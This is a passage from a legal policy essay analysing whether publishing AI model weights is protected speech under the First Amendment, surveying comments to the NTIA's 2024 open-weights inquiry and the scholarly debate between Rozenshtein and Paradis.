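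CDT has since taken a firmer position on model outputs. According to The Deep View's *Why the First Amendment should protect AI speech*, in July 2026 it published a report by its free expression deputy director, Becca Branum, arguing that the First Amendment covers what AI models produce because both users and developers make expressive choices about it. The right to receive has also had a small success in court, though in a case that did not involve downloading weights. In *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, Branum (2026) points to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of a fourteen-year-old who had spent months talking to an AI character. The judge declined at that early stage to hold that the model's output was speech, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it.

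### From outputs back to weights

A court could accept that the First Amendment protects a model's answers without concluding that the weights are speech too. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the text people produce with a model but probably not the weights.

Model weights fall somewhere between Judge Patel's piano roll and a printing press. The roll holds a finished work for a machine to play back. Weights and presses don't, and nobody thinks a press is itself speech, however much expression it produces. But weights shape what a model writes far more than a press shapes a newspaper. CDT likened weights to the roll by using the word "reading", which fits the roll better than it fits weights.

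The developer's own choices might better support a claim that weights are protected speech. Developers train their models to refuse some requests and to answer others in a particular tone, and CDT suggested in its policy advice that courts may regard decisions about what a model is allowed to output as editorial. The weights implement those decisions. On this reasoning, a carefully tuned chat model would have a stronger claim than a raw model that has only learned to continue text. CDT did not make this connection when it discussed weights, and it would be awkward for open models, since anyone who downloads the weights can undo the developer's decisions by fine-tuning.

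Users could also challenge a restriction without claiming that weights are speech. Paper and ink are not speech, but in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink newspapers used because it singled out the press, and a few large newspapers in particular. A law that singled out the weights of text-producing models might burden reading and writing in a similar way. This claim is more modest than CDT's and easier to defend, though a court would want to know how heavy the burden was.

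How much a ban on posting weights would burden users depends on their alternatives. Closed models would remain available, and if they gave the same answers, users would lose little. CDT's argument about marginal risk makes this point harder for it to answer. CDT maintained that wrongdoers can already get much the same help from closed models and the internet. To the extent that this is true, the government has less reason for a ban, but ordinary readers also have a weaker complaint because they can get the same information elsewhere. CDT's best answer is its warning, earlier in the comment, that a handful of closed providers could end up deciding what knowledge and expression people may have. Open weights let people bypass those providers, which benefits readers but is also why open weights worry supporters of restrictions.

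### The ranking of policies

CDT discussed four kinds of policy "in descending order from most to least serious constitutional questions", starting with licensing before release. It meant any rule that made developers or distributors get permission before making weights widely available, whether from the government or from a private body the government had chosen, such as an industry association. Punishment after publication may frighten people into silence, but a licence requirement stops everyone from publishing until they get permission, and the lost time cannot be recovered.

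CDT argued that a licensing scheme would "almost certainly fail" without strong procedural safeguards, such as clear and objective criteria, time limits and prompt court review. Mark and Scher add the *Freedman* rule that the government carries the burden of proof. They also cite the ruling on Chicago's park permits, which makes CDT's "almost certainly" too strong for a content-neutral licence.

CDT placed transparency duties second. It wanted developers to explain their training data, fine-tuning and filters, but a law requiring this would compel speech. Courts can be strict about compelled speech outside advertising. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), which CDT cited, the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they collected went to charities.

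CDT thought that courts would probably be harder on a reporting duty that covered every open model, including those from academics and hobbyists, than on one limited to commercial developers. Requiring facts about a model is legally safer than requiring scores for how much hate speech or election disinformation it produces, because a published score puts pressure on the developer to change what the model says. A confidential report to a regulator is also safer than a public one. CDT was undecided about whether developers should have to report before release. Officials might then pressure them not to publish, turning the duty into an informal licensing requirement, but an early report might also be the only way for the government to learn of a serious danger in time.

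A later case suggests that transparency belonged roughly in the middle of the ranking. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. But the judge said xAI, which had sued, had "a distinct possibility" of winning its First Amendment claim as the case develops.

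CDT ranked duties to assess and manage risks third. It did not explain why these should trouble courts less than transparency duties, though perhaps it was because a developer can assess a model without publishing anything. But the one case it cited, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2023), went against the government. California had required websites to assess how their services might harm children and to plan how to reduce those harms, and a federal judge found that the requirement would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny. CDT advised the NTIA to focus assessments on what a model does rather than on the content of its output. Testing whether a model can break into a computer network would fit that advice, but reviewing its answers about an election would not. Requiring such a review would probably be more constitutionally doubtful than requiring a developer to report the model's size. Whether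 risk duties are less vulnerable than transparency duties therefore depends heavily on how they are drafted.

CDT saw the fewest problems with rules for specific uses of a model. An employer that screens job applicants with a model must obey anti-discrimination laws wherever the model came from, and those laws regulate hiring, not publication. For similar reasons, CDT saw little or no problem with the government setting standards for the models it buys, suing companies that market a model deceptively, or prosecuting people who use one to commit a crime.

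CDT also made a practical argument for addressing discrimination by regulating uses. It argued that whether a model treats people fairly depends on how they use it, and cited research that had found no correlation between bias in a base model and bias in the applications built on it, though it acknowledged that the research overall was mixed. The case for regulating uses is much weaker for weapons. Inspectors cannot visit a person who runs a model at home to plan an attack as they would visit a business, and prosecution comes after the attack. The policies that CDT thought safest under the Constitution therefore do the least about the dangers that led to section 4.6.

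### A licence requirement, before and after redesign

CDT ended with seven factors that make a rule about open models more or less likely to survive. The last, which it described as the most important, is that narrow measures that address "evidence-based problems with evidence-based solutions" will do better than broad ones aimed at speculative risks. This applies the long-standing requirement of narrow tailoring to a field with little evidence. CDT complained that many proposals responded to dangers nobody had demonstrated, or required tests that might not measure the danger. Others, it said, would prohibit the release of something useful to large numbers of people without showing that so broad a measure was necessary. It also objected to triggers that do not clearly correspond to any particular risk, such as the number of floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs)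 used in training.

A hypothetical law shows how the factors work. Anyone would need a licence from the Commerce Department to post the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure that Executive Order 14110 used for a reporting duty. The department could refuse whenever it thought that release would be inconsistent with national security. It would have no deadline, and a rejected developer could not go to court.

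The compute threshold for requiring a licence is a poor measure of danger. Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens and then by six. A model with 400 billion weights would need no licence if trained on 40 trillion tokens (9.6 × 10^25 operations) but would need one if trained on 42 trillion (about 1.01 × 10^26), though 5% more text is unlikely to make it dangerous. Evo, the DNA model that somebody fine-tuned on viral data, had about 7 billion weights and was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. Its training took about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, thousands of times less than the threshold.

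A redesigned law could keep the compute threshold but use it only to decide who must notify the government. The table compares both versions on CDT's factors.

| CDT's factor | Original licence | Redesigned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that apply after publication are safer than prior restraints | Nobody may publish without permission | Developers may publish after 60 days unless a court stops them |
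| A prior restraint needs procedural safeguards | Vague standard, no deadline, no appeal | Listed dangers, a 30-day limit for the government to sue, and a quick hearing at which it carries the burden of proof |
| Restrictions on commercial speakers are safer | Covers companies, universities and hobbyists alike | Only commercial developers must give notice |
| Objective facts are safer to demand than editorial decisions | Officials may ask for anything | Notice states size, training compute and the results of specified tests |
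| Functional aspects are safer to regulate than expressive content | Officials may refuse because of what a model says | Tests measure help with listed dangerous tasks, and ignore opinions |
| Reports to a regulator are safer than public ones | No rule on confidentiality | Notice is confidential |
| Narrow rules based on evidence are safer than broad ones | Compute alone triggers the licence | A court may stop a release only if the model adds substantially to the help available elsewhere |

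CDT also advised legislators to write their laws so that the rest could remain in force if a court struck down one part. A law could then keep the notice duty even if a court struck down the power to stop a release.

The redesigned rule would face fewer objections, but some of the improvements conflict with each other. A notice duty limited to companies would not cover Evo's developers, who were led by a non-profit research institute. Mark and Scher note that a narrowly tailored rule must restrict neither too little speech nor too much, and a court might ask why a dangerous model from a laboratory is less urgent than one from a company.

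A bigger difficulty with replacing the compute trigger with a test of dangerous abilities is that the new test may not look content-neutral, as the compute trigger does. Mark and Scher concede that a court might then apply strict scrutiny. They think a rule could still pass if it defined the dangerous information precisely, and they suggest OpenAI's and Anthropic's risk frameworks as incomplete templates. The government would face a stricter legal standard, but the rule would fit its purpose much better. CDT listed preferences for functional rules and for evidence-based ones but did not discuss what to do when they conflict.

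The evidence may also be hard to get. CDT doubted that existing tests reliably measured risk, so the government would often be unable to prove danger even where it existed. Free speech law normally makes the government bear that uncertainty. Doing so is riskier with model weights, because nobody can withdraw them if they turn out to be dangerous. CDT accepted that open models might become seriously dangerous, and urged the government to invest in testing and monitor new models so that it would have evidence if they did.

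Good procedures also don't settle what the government has to prove. Maryland's film censors could lawfully ban only unprotected films, such as obscene ones. If model weights are protected speech, a judge asked to stop a release might instead apply the standard from the *Pentagon Papers* case, which Mark and Scher describe as direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A test result showing that a model could help someone make a weapon might not meet that standard.

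Congress could avoid that dispute by dropping the power to stop a release and instead making developers liable if they publish without running the tests. CDT's first factor favours this approach. Liability would give a large company a strong reason to be careful, but it would do little to deter an anonymous developer with no assets, and it would apply only after the weights were public.

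## What other groups, developers and venture investors told the inquiry

The Abundance Institute was more confident than CDT that the First Amendment protects model weights. CDT had conceded that nobody can read weights directly and that this might matter in court. In about two pages of the institute's comment, Chilson and Whitehair treated this issue as settled, because object code is also meant for machines and a judge had compared it to music.

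### The comparison with object code

Chilson and Whitehair argued that the worries behind section 4.6 echoed those that had led the government to class encryption software as a munition. They quoted Judge Patel's comparison of object code to a player-piano roll. Object code communicates information to a computer, and they argued that weights do the same to a computer running an inference engine, their name for the software that runs a model. They also quoted her remark that purely functional instructions, such as technical information about building a hydrogen bomb, can be speech. They concluded that people who wish to publish weights have a protected speech interest in doing so.

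The only court decision they cited on this point was Patel's ruling, which concerned source code. *Corley* would have been stronger authority on object code, but Corley lost that case. The hydrogen bomb example has a similar weakness, because a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* from printing such information. If a court accepted the comparison with object code, a developer would have a First Amendment case but could still lose it.

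Their history of the encryption dispute also stops too early. They wrote that lawsuits and the spread of strong encryption abroad led President Clinton to take commercial encryption software off the munitions list, but left out that the Commerce Department kept the licence requirement.

The comparison between weights and object code is partly right. Both are long strings of numbers that few people read, and both matter mainly because of what a computer does with them. Public Knowledge, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, likened releasing weights alone to releasing compiled software as freeware, meaning a free program without its source code (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024, *Comments of Public Knowledge*). Its point was that such a release reveals rather little, and that a truly open AI system would also need documentation, training code and at least detailed information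 about the data. Judges Fletcher and Martin protected source code because programmers use it to explain methods to each other, so if weights explain little, the judges' reasoning gives less support to the claim that releasing them is speech.

Unlike object code, weights are also not a translation of anything a person wrote. A compiler translates a programmer's instructions, so the object code still contains the programmer's method, and a skilled reader can recover some of it.

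Strictly speaking, weights are numbers that the inference engine multiplies by, and the instructions are in the engine itself. Suppose a simple program estimates the monthly rent of a flat in dollars by starting from 400, adding 20 for each square metre and subtracting 50 for each kilometre from the nearest station. A flat of 50 square metres that is 2 kilometres away comes to 1,300. The formula is the code, and 20 and −50 are weights. Anyone can read these weights, and a person who published them would be telling readers something about rents. A court would probably call that speech, so weights do not fall outside the First Amendment merely because they are numbers. A language model's weights are a harder case because nobody can read them in this way.

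The weakest step in the argument is the claim that communicating information to a computer is enough to make something speech, which Judge Newman rejected in *Corley*. If instructing a machine were enough, thermostat settings and the code on a hotel key card would be speech too. Rozenshtein describes weights in almost the same way as Chilson and Whitehair, as mainly machine-readable instructions, but disagrees with them about whether instructing a machine is speech.

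A stronger version of the claim would be that weights communicate something to the people who study them. Chilson and Whitehair did not argue this, but other respondents supplied evidence for it. Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used site for sharing models, listed research that needs the weights or more access than most APIs offer. Researchers use this access to measure a model's energy consumption on controlled hardware, to test how much of its training data it has memorised, and to look for hidden biases. One group used Llama 2, an open model, to help develop a way to extract part of a closed model through its API, which exposed the weakness before attackers could use it widely.

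This evidence fits Newman's reasoning better because it concerns what one researcher can pass on to another. The government could reply that scientists also learn a great deal from laboratory mice, but sending a colleague a mouse is not speech. A court would have to decide whether published weights are more like a data set, which communicates information, or a laboratory specimen.

### Hosts, users and rules about answers

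Chilson and Whitehair argued that others besides the publishers of weights have speech interests at stake. They listed sites that host open projects, such as GitHub; companies that rent out computers running an inference engine; developers who build applications on open models; and people who use those applications to create something expressive. The list matters in practice because it increases the number of people who might sue, especially when the developer is foreign.

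Users have the strongest claim, because it does not depend on whether the weights are speech. A host resembles a bookseller. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them, because careful sellers would then stock only the few books they had inspected. But booksellers have that protection because books are speech, so a host's claim depends heavily on whether the weights are speech. A company that rents out computers to run whatever model the customer chooses has a weaker claim still, because it is more like a power company.

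Chilson and Whitehair made a similar comparison in the policy part of their comment. They wrote that governments regulate the direct risks of generating electricity but do not limit generation to stop people from powering television transmitters that broadcast lies. They thought governments should likewise punish harmful uses of AI models rather than restrict the models. This is a sensible policy argument, but it fits badly with the claim that publishing weights is speech. Nobody thinks electricity is speech, so a government lawyer could quote the comparison in court.

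Chilson and Whitehair could make a stronger First Amendment argument from their own experience. The Abundance Institute was building AI tools with Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, partly because it was cheap and partly because the institute takes positions on AI policy that companies may dislike, and it did not want to depend on a model that one of those companies controlled. Chilson and Whitehair mentioned this as a benefit of open models but did not connect it to the First Amendment. An advocacy group in this position could show a court concretely how a ban on open weights would burden its speech.

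Their argument was stronger when they called for strict scrutiny of any rule that makes models answer in ways the government prefers. A law that made every model give the official account of a war would almost certainly fail. A law that made models refuse to explain how to produce nerve gas would also depend on the subject of the answer, so a court might well apply strict scrutiny to it too, but the government would have a compelling interest and might win.

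This argument applies to closed models as much as open ones, and it would not help a developer challenge a ban that applied regardless of a model's output. With open models, the government might also struggle to show that requiring refusals would reduce harm, because users can remove them by fine-tuning.

Chilson and Whitehair asked that any recommendations to the White House acknowledge "the clear First Amendment constraints on government action in this area". In their conclusion, they said more cautiously that restrictions were likely to raise significant First Amendment concerns. This wording was more accurate, because no court had yet ruled on model weights and the constraints were far from clear.

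### Mozilla's footnote and the joint letter

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long promoted open-source software, was much more cautious. Mozilla (2024) summarised its comment as a case for openness based on competition, open science, and the spread of innovation and its benefits through the economy. In a footnote on page 10, it wrote that an argument "could be made" that the constitutional protection of source code extends to sharing weights, but it did not say that it found the argument convincing.

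Mozilla and CDT also drafted the joint letter to the Commerce Secretary, which 23 organisations and 24 academics signed. The organisations included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had represented Bernstein, and two non-profits that develop open models, EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI. Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on free speech and AI output that CDT relied on, signed as individuals.

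*Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), a signed letter, argued that open models have large benefits, that policy should rest on clear evidence of marginal risk, and that the government should address well-defined risks by narrow means. On the last point, the signers warned that export controls might unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue, could do considerable economic damage, and might be impractical. They preferred enforcing specific laws against specific harms, in areas such as civil rights and unfair trade.

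In a footnote to the letter, the signers said courts may find that export controls on publishing weights raise a First Amendment issue and that the government has failed to justify them, as courts had "previously held" about encryption source code. They cited *Junger*, which did not decide whether the government had justified its controls, and the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein*, which they noted the court had withdrawn. Patel's decisions against the export rules would have been a fair example, though not a binding one.

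The letter's claim is also narrower than the Abundance Institute's, because it concerns export controls and "scientific speech". That term fits a university laboratory that publishes a model alongside a paper better than a company that releases a commercial product, although the same weights may serve both purposes. The signers also accepted that openness may sometimes make the risks of AI worse. Unlike Chilson and Whitehair, they did not ask the NTIA to discuss the First Amendment in its report.

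The joint letter shows that concern about the First Amendment extended beyond the groups that wrote about it in their own comments, but not how strongly each signer held the view. A group could have signed because it agreed with the economic argument and saw no reason to object to one cautious clause about the Constitution. The letter's constitutional claim, which signers such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation endorsed, is only that broad export controls on weights may be unconstitutional.

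### Free speech in passing

Public Knowledge signed the letter, but its own comment mentioned free speech only briefly. Garcia and colleagues thought that very stringent requirements on general-purpose AI systems would probably lead to draconian policies and to systems that "create entirely new problems for privacy, free speech, and technological innovation". They had just quoted the writer Cory Doctorow, who argues that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the forbidden ones, and that the closest anyone can get is a computer with spyware. They worried that a model built to prevent all misuse would have to police its users, but they made no claim about what the First Amendment allows.

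One of their proposals might conflict with the First Amendment. They suggested that developers could submit open models for safety testing and certification. A developer whose model passed would face lenient liability rules, while one who skipped certification would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harms, which means paying for them however careful the developer had been.

The second half of that bargain looks doubtful if weights are speech. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people fell critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which ones to eat. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher strictly liable because product liability law covers objects, not the ideas in a book. But the judges suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to do what its designers intended. Model weights could be treated either as ideas or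 as a product. Garcia and colleagues did not discuss the problem, though their comparison with compiled freeware points towards treating weights as a product.

Castro (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, recounted the encryption dispute without mentioning any court rulings. Castro described how Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991 and how the government investigated him for breaking the export rules, then dropped the case. Castro concluded that the controls failed to keep encryption from criminals and deprived American users and businesses of good security. A practical argument like this can persuade an agency to leave a technology alone, but it does not stop a later administration from trying again to restrict it.

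Castro mentioned free speech once, in a passage urging the United States to defend the free flow of data across borders. He warned that some governments could restrict the sharing of weights "to limit free speech". He seems to have had censorship abroad in mind, and he did not say that an American restriction would be unconstitutional. The center's parent organisation, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, did sign the joint letter.

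Castro also made a policy argument that could be useful in a First Amendment case. He wrote that a language model that explains how to make a bomb may seem to be a security risk, but similar information is readily available online, and it would be inconsistent to treat the model differently from a search engine that finds it. Judges are suspicious of a speech restriction that covers one source of a danger and ignores others that are just as bad, because this suggests that the rule will not achieve its purpose or that it has a different one. The argument is weaker if a model does more than a search engine can, for example by correcting the user's mistakes.

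### Civil rights, research and competition

The ACLU submitted a joint comment (2024) with the Center for American Progress, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and the National Fair Housing Alliance. The comment contains no First Amendment argument, although the ACLU is perhaps the best-known defender of free speech in the United States and its Ohio affiliate had represented Peter Junger. The four groups wrote mainly about discrimination in areas such as housing, jobs, credit and health care, and argued that openness lets outsiders check the systems responsible.

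One of their examples was PATTERN, a tool that federal prisons use to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. Its developers used data about rearrests and returns to custody, which partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest and where. The groups said that information about the tool's data, weights and design had been essential to assessing it. Their closest remark to a free speech argument came at the end, where they said that less concentrated markets can increase "the diversity of voices".

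The civil rights groups supported requiring employers and their software vendors to audit hiring systems and make the results public, and they opposed exempting open models from such rules. CDT had ranked transparency duties second on its list of constitutionally doubtful policies. A ruling that gave developers strong speech rights over their models might have helped companies resist the disclosures the groups wanted. The groups did not give this as a reason for leaving out the First Amendment, and they may simply have concentrated on their own subject.

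New America's Open Technology Institute, a think-tank programme, also signed the letter but made no speech claim of its own. *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute* (Trivedi and Meysenburg, 2024) contains the words "First Amendment" only in the name of an institute it cites. It quotes several passages from the joint letter, but not the constitutional one. It also draws on a 1999 article by the law professor Lawrence Lessig to connect open software with open societies, but as a matter of values, not legal rights.

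They argued for open models on grounds of cybersecurity, foreign policy, public accountability, competition and community control. They doubted, for example, that a ban would do much to hold back China, because the Chinese government would rather train models it controls than rely on American ones that might contain security flaws. They also identified the production of sexual images of children as an area where open models were already doing measurable harm. The First Amendment does not protect images of real children being abused, so it would offer little protection to a developer whose model was made to produce them. A general image model is harder to classify, because the same weights can also produce lawful pictures.

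Hugging Face had a more direct interest than any of these groups, since a ban on posting weights would apply to its site. Chilson and Whitehair had said that hosts have speech interests, but Hugging Face did not claim any, and it used the word "speech" only in the phrase "hate speech". It defended open weights by arguing that they help research, competition, privacy and safety testing.

It also described how it moderates models. It had limited the use of GPT-4chan, a model whose training made it unusually likely to produce harassing text, and of models that imitate a person's voice or likeness without consent. It let developers restrict access to their models and required documentation for models with more than 10,000 downloads. These practices could support a First Amendment challenge, because a host that chooses what to carry has a better claim to be exercising editorial judgement than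 one that stores anything. A court could also compare a ban with moderation by hosts, which is less restrictive but cannot reach copies shared through BitTorrent.

The business groups and their allies mostly argued about innovation and evidence. SIIA is a trade association with about 375 members in software and information, including academic publishers. Its *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) covers the history of open-source software, competition and incompatible licences in its answer to the NTIA's question about legal issues, but raises no constitutional point there. SIIA favoured regulating harmful uses and wanted direct government oversight of models only under a narrow definition of "dual-use".

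Stout (2024), writing for a research centre that is often sceptical of regulation, argued in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* that the government should stay neutral between open and closed development and act on actual harms rather than speculative risks. He warned that the executive order's reporting duties might "chill" open-source work, meaning that small developers might be unable to afford compliance. First Amendment lawyers use the word differently, for rules that deter people from speaking, but his evidence about costs could still help a lawyer argue that a rule burdens more speech than necessary.

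### Venture investors and large developers

Several of the richest defenders of open models also commented, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Meta, the developer of Llama. A free speech argument from either would have been significant because they could afford to take it to court. In its short summaries of their comments, the Open Source Initiative reported arguments about economics and safety.

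According to these summaries, Andreessen Horowitz told the NTIA to be wary of general claims about the dangers of open models, especially from AI companies that wanted protection from competitors. Y Combinator, which funds early-stage start-ups, said a growing number of them were building on open models. Meta asked for common standards for assessing risk and argued that the wide availability of American open models served the national interest. GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, wanted regulators to weigh evidence of possible harm against the benefits. EleutherAI called restrictions on open weights costly and of little benefit. Stability AI, which develops the image model Stable Diffusion, wanted regulation to support a varied market.

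None of these summaries mentions free speech, but they are a poor guide to the full comments. The Open Source Initiative left Castro's sentence about free speech out of its summary of his comment. It mentioned the joint letter but not the letter's constitutional warning, and it did not summarise the comments from CDT or the Abundance Institute. These companies' later statements about AI and free speech do not establish what they told the NTIA in March 2024. EleutherAI's position is a little clearer, because it signed the letter.

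### Who raised free speech

The table compares eleven comments and the joint letter. The docket has more than 300 comments, and these eleven are not a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for the rest.

| Respondent | Treatment of free speech | Details |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Constitutional claim | Eight pages, confident about code and tentative about weights |
| Abundance Institute (Chilson and Whitehair) | Constitutional claim | About two pages, based on the comparison with object code |
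| Joint letter | Constitutional claim | One clause and a footnote, about export controls |
| Mozilla | Constitutional claim, not endorsed | A footnote on an argument that "could be made" |
| Public Knowledge (Garcia and colleagues) | Passing mention | Strict requirements could create problems for free speech |
| Center for Data Innovation (Castro) | Passing mention | Some governments could restrict weights to limit speech |
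| ACLU and three other groups | Other grounds | Civil rights, auditing, competition |
| Open Technology Institute (Trivedi and Meysenburg) | Other grounds | Security, foreign policy, accountability, competition |
| Hugging Face | Other grounds | Research, competition, privacy, safety |
| SIIA | Other grounds | Research, innovation, competition |
| International Center for Law & Economics (Stout) | Other grounds | Innovation and competition, neutral between open and closed models |
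| US Chamber of Commerce | Other grounds | Innovation, security, sound science |

The short deadline may explain some of the silence on free speech, since a constitutional argument takes time to research. The government refused the 60-day extension that the US Chamber of Commerce and other associations had requested, and the Chamber complained that the NTIA might miss important issues as a result. But CDT submitted forty pages by the same deadline, so lack of time cannot be the whole explanation.

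Many respondents may also have thought they did not need the First Amendment. The NTIA was deciding what to recommend, and respondents could hope for a favourable recommendation if they persuaded it that the evidence of marginal risk was thin. That argument would fail if someone showed that open models were dangerous, but a constitutional right would still constrain the government.

Leaving out the free speech argument probably didn't weaken these respondents' legal position. Courts sometimes refuse to hear an objection to a rule if nobody raised it while the agency was drafting it. But the NTIA was only writing a report, so a company that said nothing about free speech in 2024 could still challenge a later restriction under the First Amendment.

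## Objections to the claim that publishing weights is protected speech

Alan Rozenshtein published his objection in Lawfare on 4 April 2024, eight days after the comment period closed. He was responding to the joint letter to the Commerce Secretary, which warned that export controls on weights might be unconstitutional. Rozenshtein generally supports open models and disagreed only with the claim that the First Amendment protects their distribution. He argued that courts protect code when people use it to communicate, and that people do not use weights that way. He added that calling weights scientific data does not change this, and that most users do not need the weights. His critics mainly dispute the claim that people do not communicate through weights.

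### How far the encryption rulings go

Rozenshtein thinks *Bernstein* established only that code can be speech, and that people wrongly remember it as establishing that all code is speech. His test for a particular program is whether its expressive function outweighs its functional role. The more that sharing code resembles ordinary conversation, or sharing an equation or a musical score, the stronger its claim to protection.

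Few lawyers would defend the slogan that all code is speech, and CDT did not rely on it. But Rozenshtein's weighing test departs from *Junger* and *Corley*, in which the appeals courts considered what code does only after deciding that it was speech. Under his test, a file that teaches researchers a little and does a great deal is not speech, so the government needs no special justification for restricting it. The courts' approach treats the same file as speech, which means a restriction has to pass at least intermediate scrutiny.

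He also understated the support for protecting object code. He wrote that courts have wisely avoided repeating Judge Patel's "mistaken holding" that distributing object code is protected expression, but Patel did not decide that question. Judge Newman later accepted in *Corley* that object code can be speech. Newman relied on evidence that programmers can read it, however, so his reasoning gives little support for protecting weights.

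Rozenshtein used Orin Kerr's padlock argument to reject the argument that weights are protected speech because sharing them is the best way to show a colleague what they are like. Kerr pointed out that robbing a bank is also an instructive way to teach bank robbery. To answer this objection, a developer would have to show that weights convey something besides facts about themselves. Research on memorised training data might show this, because it tells people about the text that went into a model.

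### Whether people communicate through weights

Rozenshtein argued that people do not communicate through weights, because the main use of weights is to make a machine run a model and because even experts cannot use a list of billions of numbers to talk to each other. To illustrate the second point, he showed the source code of a toy model next to its weights. He wrote that anyone with a basic knowledge of Python could follow the code, but that a skilled engineer could not find meaning in the numbers. The toy weights were random and therefore meaningless, but he argued that trained weights would be just as opaque.

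Early in the article he wrote that weights function "solely" as machine-readable instructions, but later he wrote that they do so "primarily". "Primarily" is easier to defend, since researchers do study weights, but it allows for some expressive use. A judge following *Junger* might then treat weights as speech and examine the government's reasons.

Two months later, he and two other law professors added an argument about authorship in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024). They wrote that weights are almost never any human being's expression because nobody writes them or can read them. They noted that leading experts had needed months and a lot of computing power to begin to make sense of one medium-sized model. They applied a Supreme Court test under which conduct is expressive if somebody intends to convey a particular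 message and viewers would probably understand it.

The Court relaxed that test in *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), a case about a parade, when it said that speech does not need a narrow, clearly stated message to be protected. Its examples included Jackson Pollock's paintings and Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". A developer therefore would not have to say what its weights mean. But people can look at a Pollock and read "Jabberwocky", so *Hurley* does not settle whether something people cannot take in directly can be speech.

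Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, replied to both articles in late July, days before the NTIA published its report. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) argued that a language model's weights are data, not instructions, and that the data represent a body of human speech. Developers choose which texts go into that body and how much each counts. Paradis compared this to editing, citing the Supreme Court's statement in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive. He wrote that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC.

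He found no rule that speech must be intelligible in its raw form. Nobody can read the marks on a CD or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable without equipment, and the First Amendment protects music even though it has no literal meaning.

However, a CD, like Patel's piano roll, holds a finished work, but software running a model cannot reproduce the training text, except for passages the model has memorised. Paradis acknowledged that models abstract far more than ordinary compression does and generally do not convey discrete ideas as a sentence does, but thought existing law gave no reason for either fact to matter. That may be because courts have rarely had to consider encoded speech that nobody can decode into the original.

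Paradis's argument about editing is more promising. He relied on the developer, whose choices affect what users read, whereas CDT relied on the people who wrote the training text. His argument works better for a developer that selects texts to give its model a point of view than for one that collects as much of the web as it can, though he maintained that even large collections involve subtle judgements.

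Even if a court accepted all this, it might not apply strict scrutiny to laws about the size and release of language models, as Paradis thought it should. Music is speech, yet the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny to the volume controls in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism*, and a limit based on computing power looks similarly neutral about content. Strict scrutiny would better suit a rule like the Chinese audits that Paradis described, in which officials check a model's training data and answers for ideas the government disapproves of.

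He also limited his argument to language models. He assumed that a model of protein folding, for example, would get only the protection that scientific data get. His argument might therefore add no protection for the biological models that most worry biosecurity experts.

Rozenshtein and Paradis disagree mainly about whether the First Amendment covers only what people can understand, with training if necessary. Neither cites a case that answers this question for something like weights. The answer may also depend on technology. Rozenshtein doubts that anyone will ever read weights directly but accepts that sophisticated computer analysis can reveal something about them. As that analysis improves, researchers will have a stronger argument that they can learn something from published weights.

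### Weights as scientific data

Rozenshtein anticipated the objection that scientists also share data nobody can usefully read, such as raw output from a seismograph. He accepted that weights are in a sense a highly compressed version of the training data. But he answered that people mainly use weights to run a model, not as a description of the world.

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* weakens that answer. Drug companies wanted pharmacy records so that their salespeople could tailor their pitches to individual doctors, and the Supreme Court did not treat this practical purpose as a reason to reject the claim that the records were speech. But in the mushroom encyclopedia case, the Ninth Circuit compared aeronautical charts to a compass and distinguished them from books of ideas. That case concerned liability for injuries, not a ban on publishing, but it suggests that judges may treat some information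 as a tool when people use it as one.

Trevino and Nikolich (2026) side with Rozenshtein in *Securing the Weights*. They argue that weights are predominantly functional and that people do not use them to communicate, so distributing them is conduct rather than speech. They add that this fits with security research, which treats weights as valuable assets that someone might steal. That doesn't help much with the constitutional question, since unreleased novels are speech and publishers guard them for the same reason.

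### Users who need the weights

Rozenshtein accepted that limits on sharing weights might violate the rights of people who want to use a model. He gave the example of a video game, which the government could not ban even though, in his view, the object code that makes it run is not speech. But he thought few users would be affected, because most people, including the hundreds of millions using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run closed models or reach a model through the cloud.

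The video game example shows that a ban on weights could be unconstitutional even if weights are not speech. The availability of other models would not necessarily make the ban constitutional. In *Schneider v. State* (1939), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that bans on handing out leaflets in the street were acceptable because people could express themselves elsewhere. Courts do consider alternatives when they review a content-neutral rule, but as part of deciding whether the restriction is justified.

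Some users, such as the Abundance Institute, also have reasons to avoid closed models. Cloud users may depend on open weights too, because a cloud company needs the weights of another developer's open model before it can offer that model. If nobody could post weights, the company would need a private agreement with the developer.

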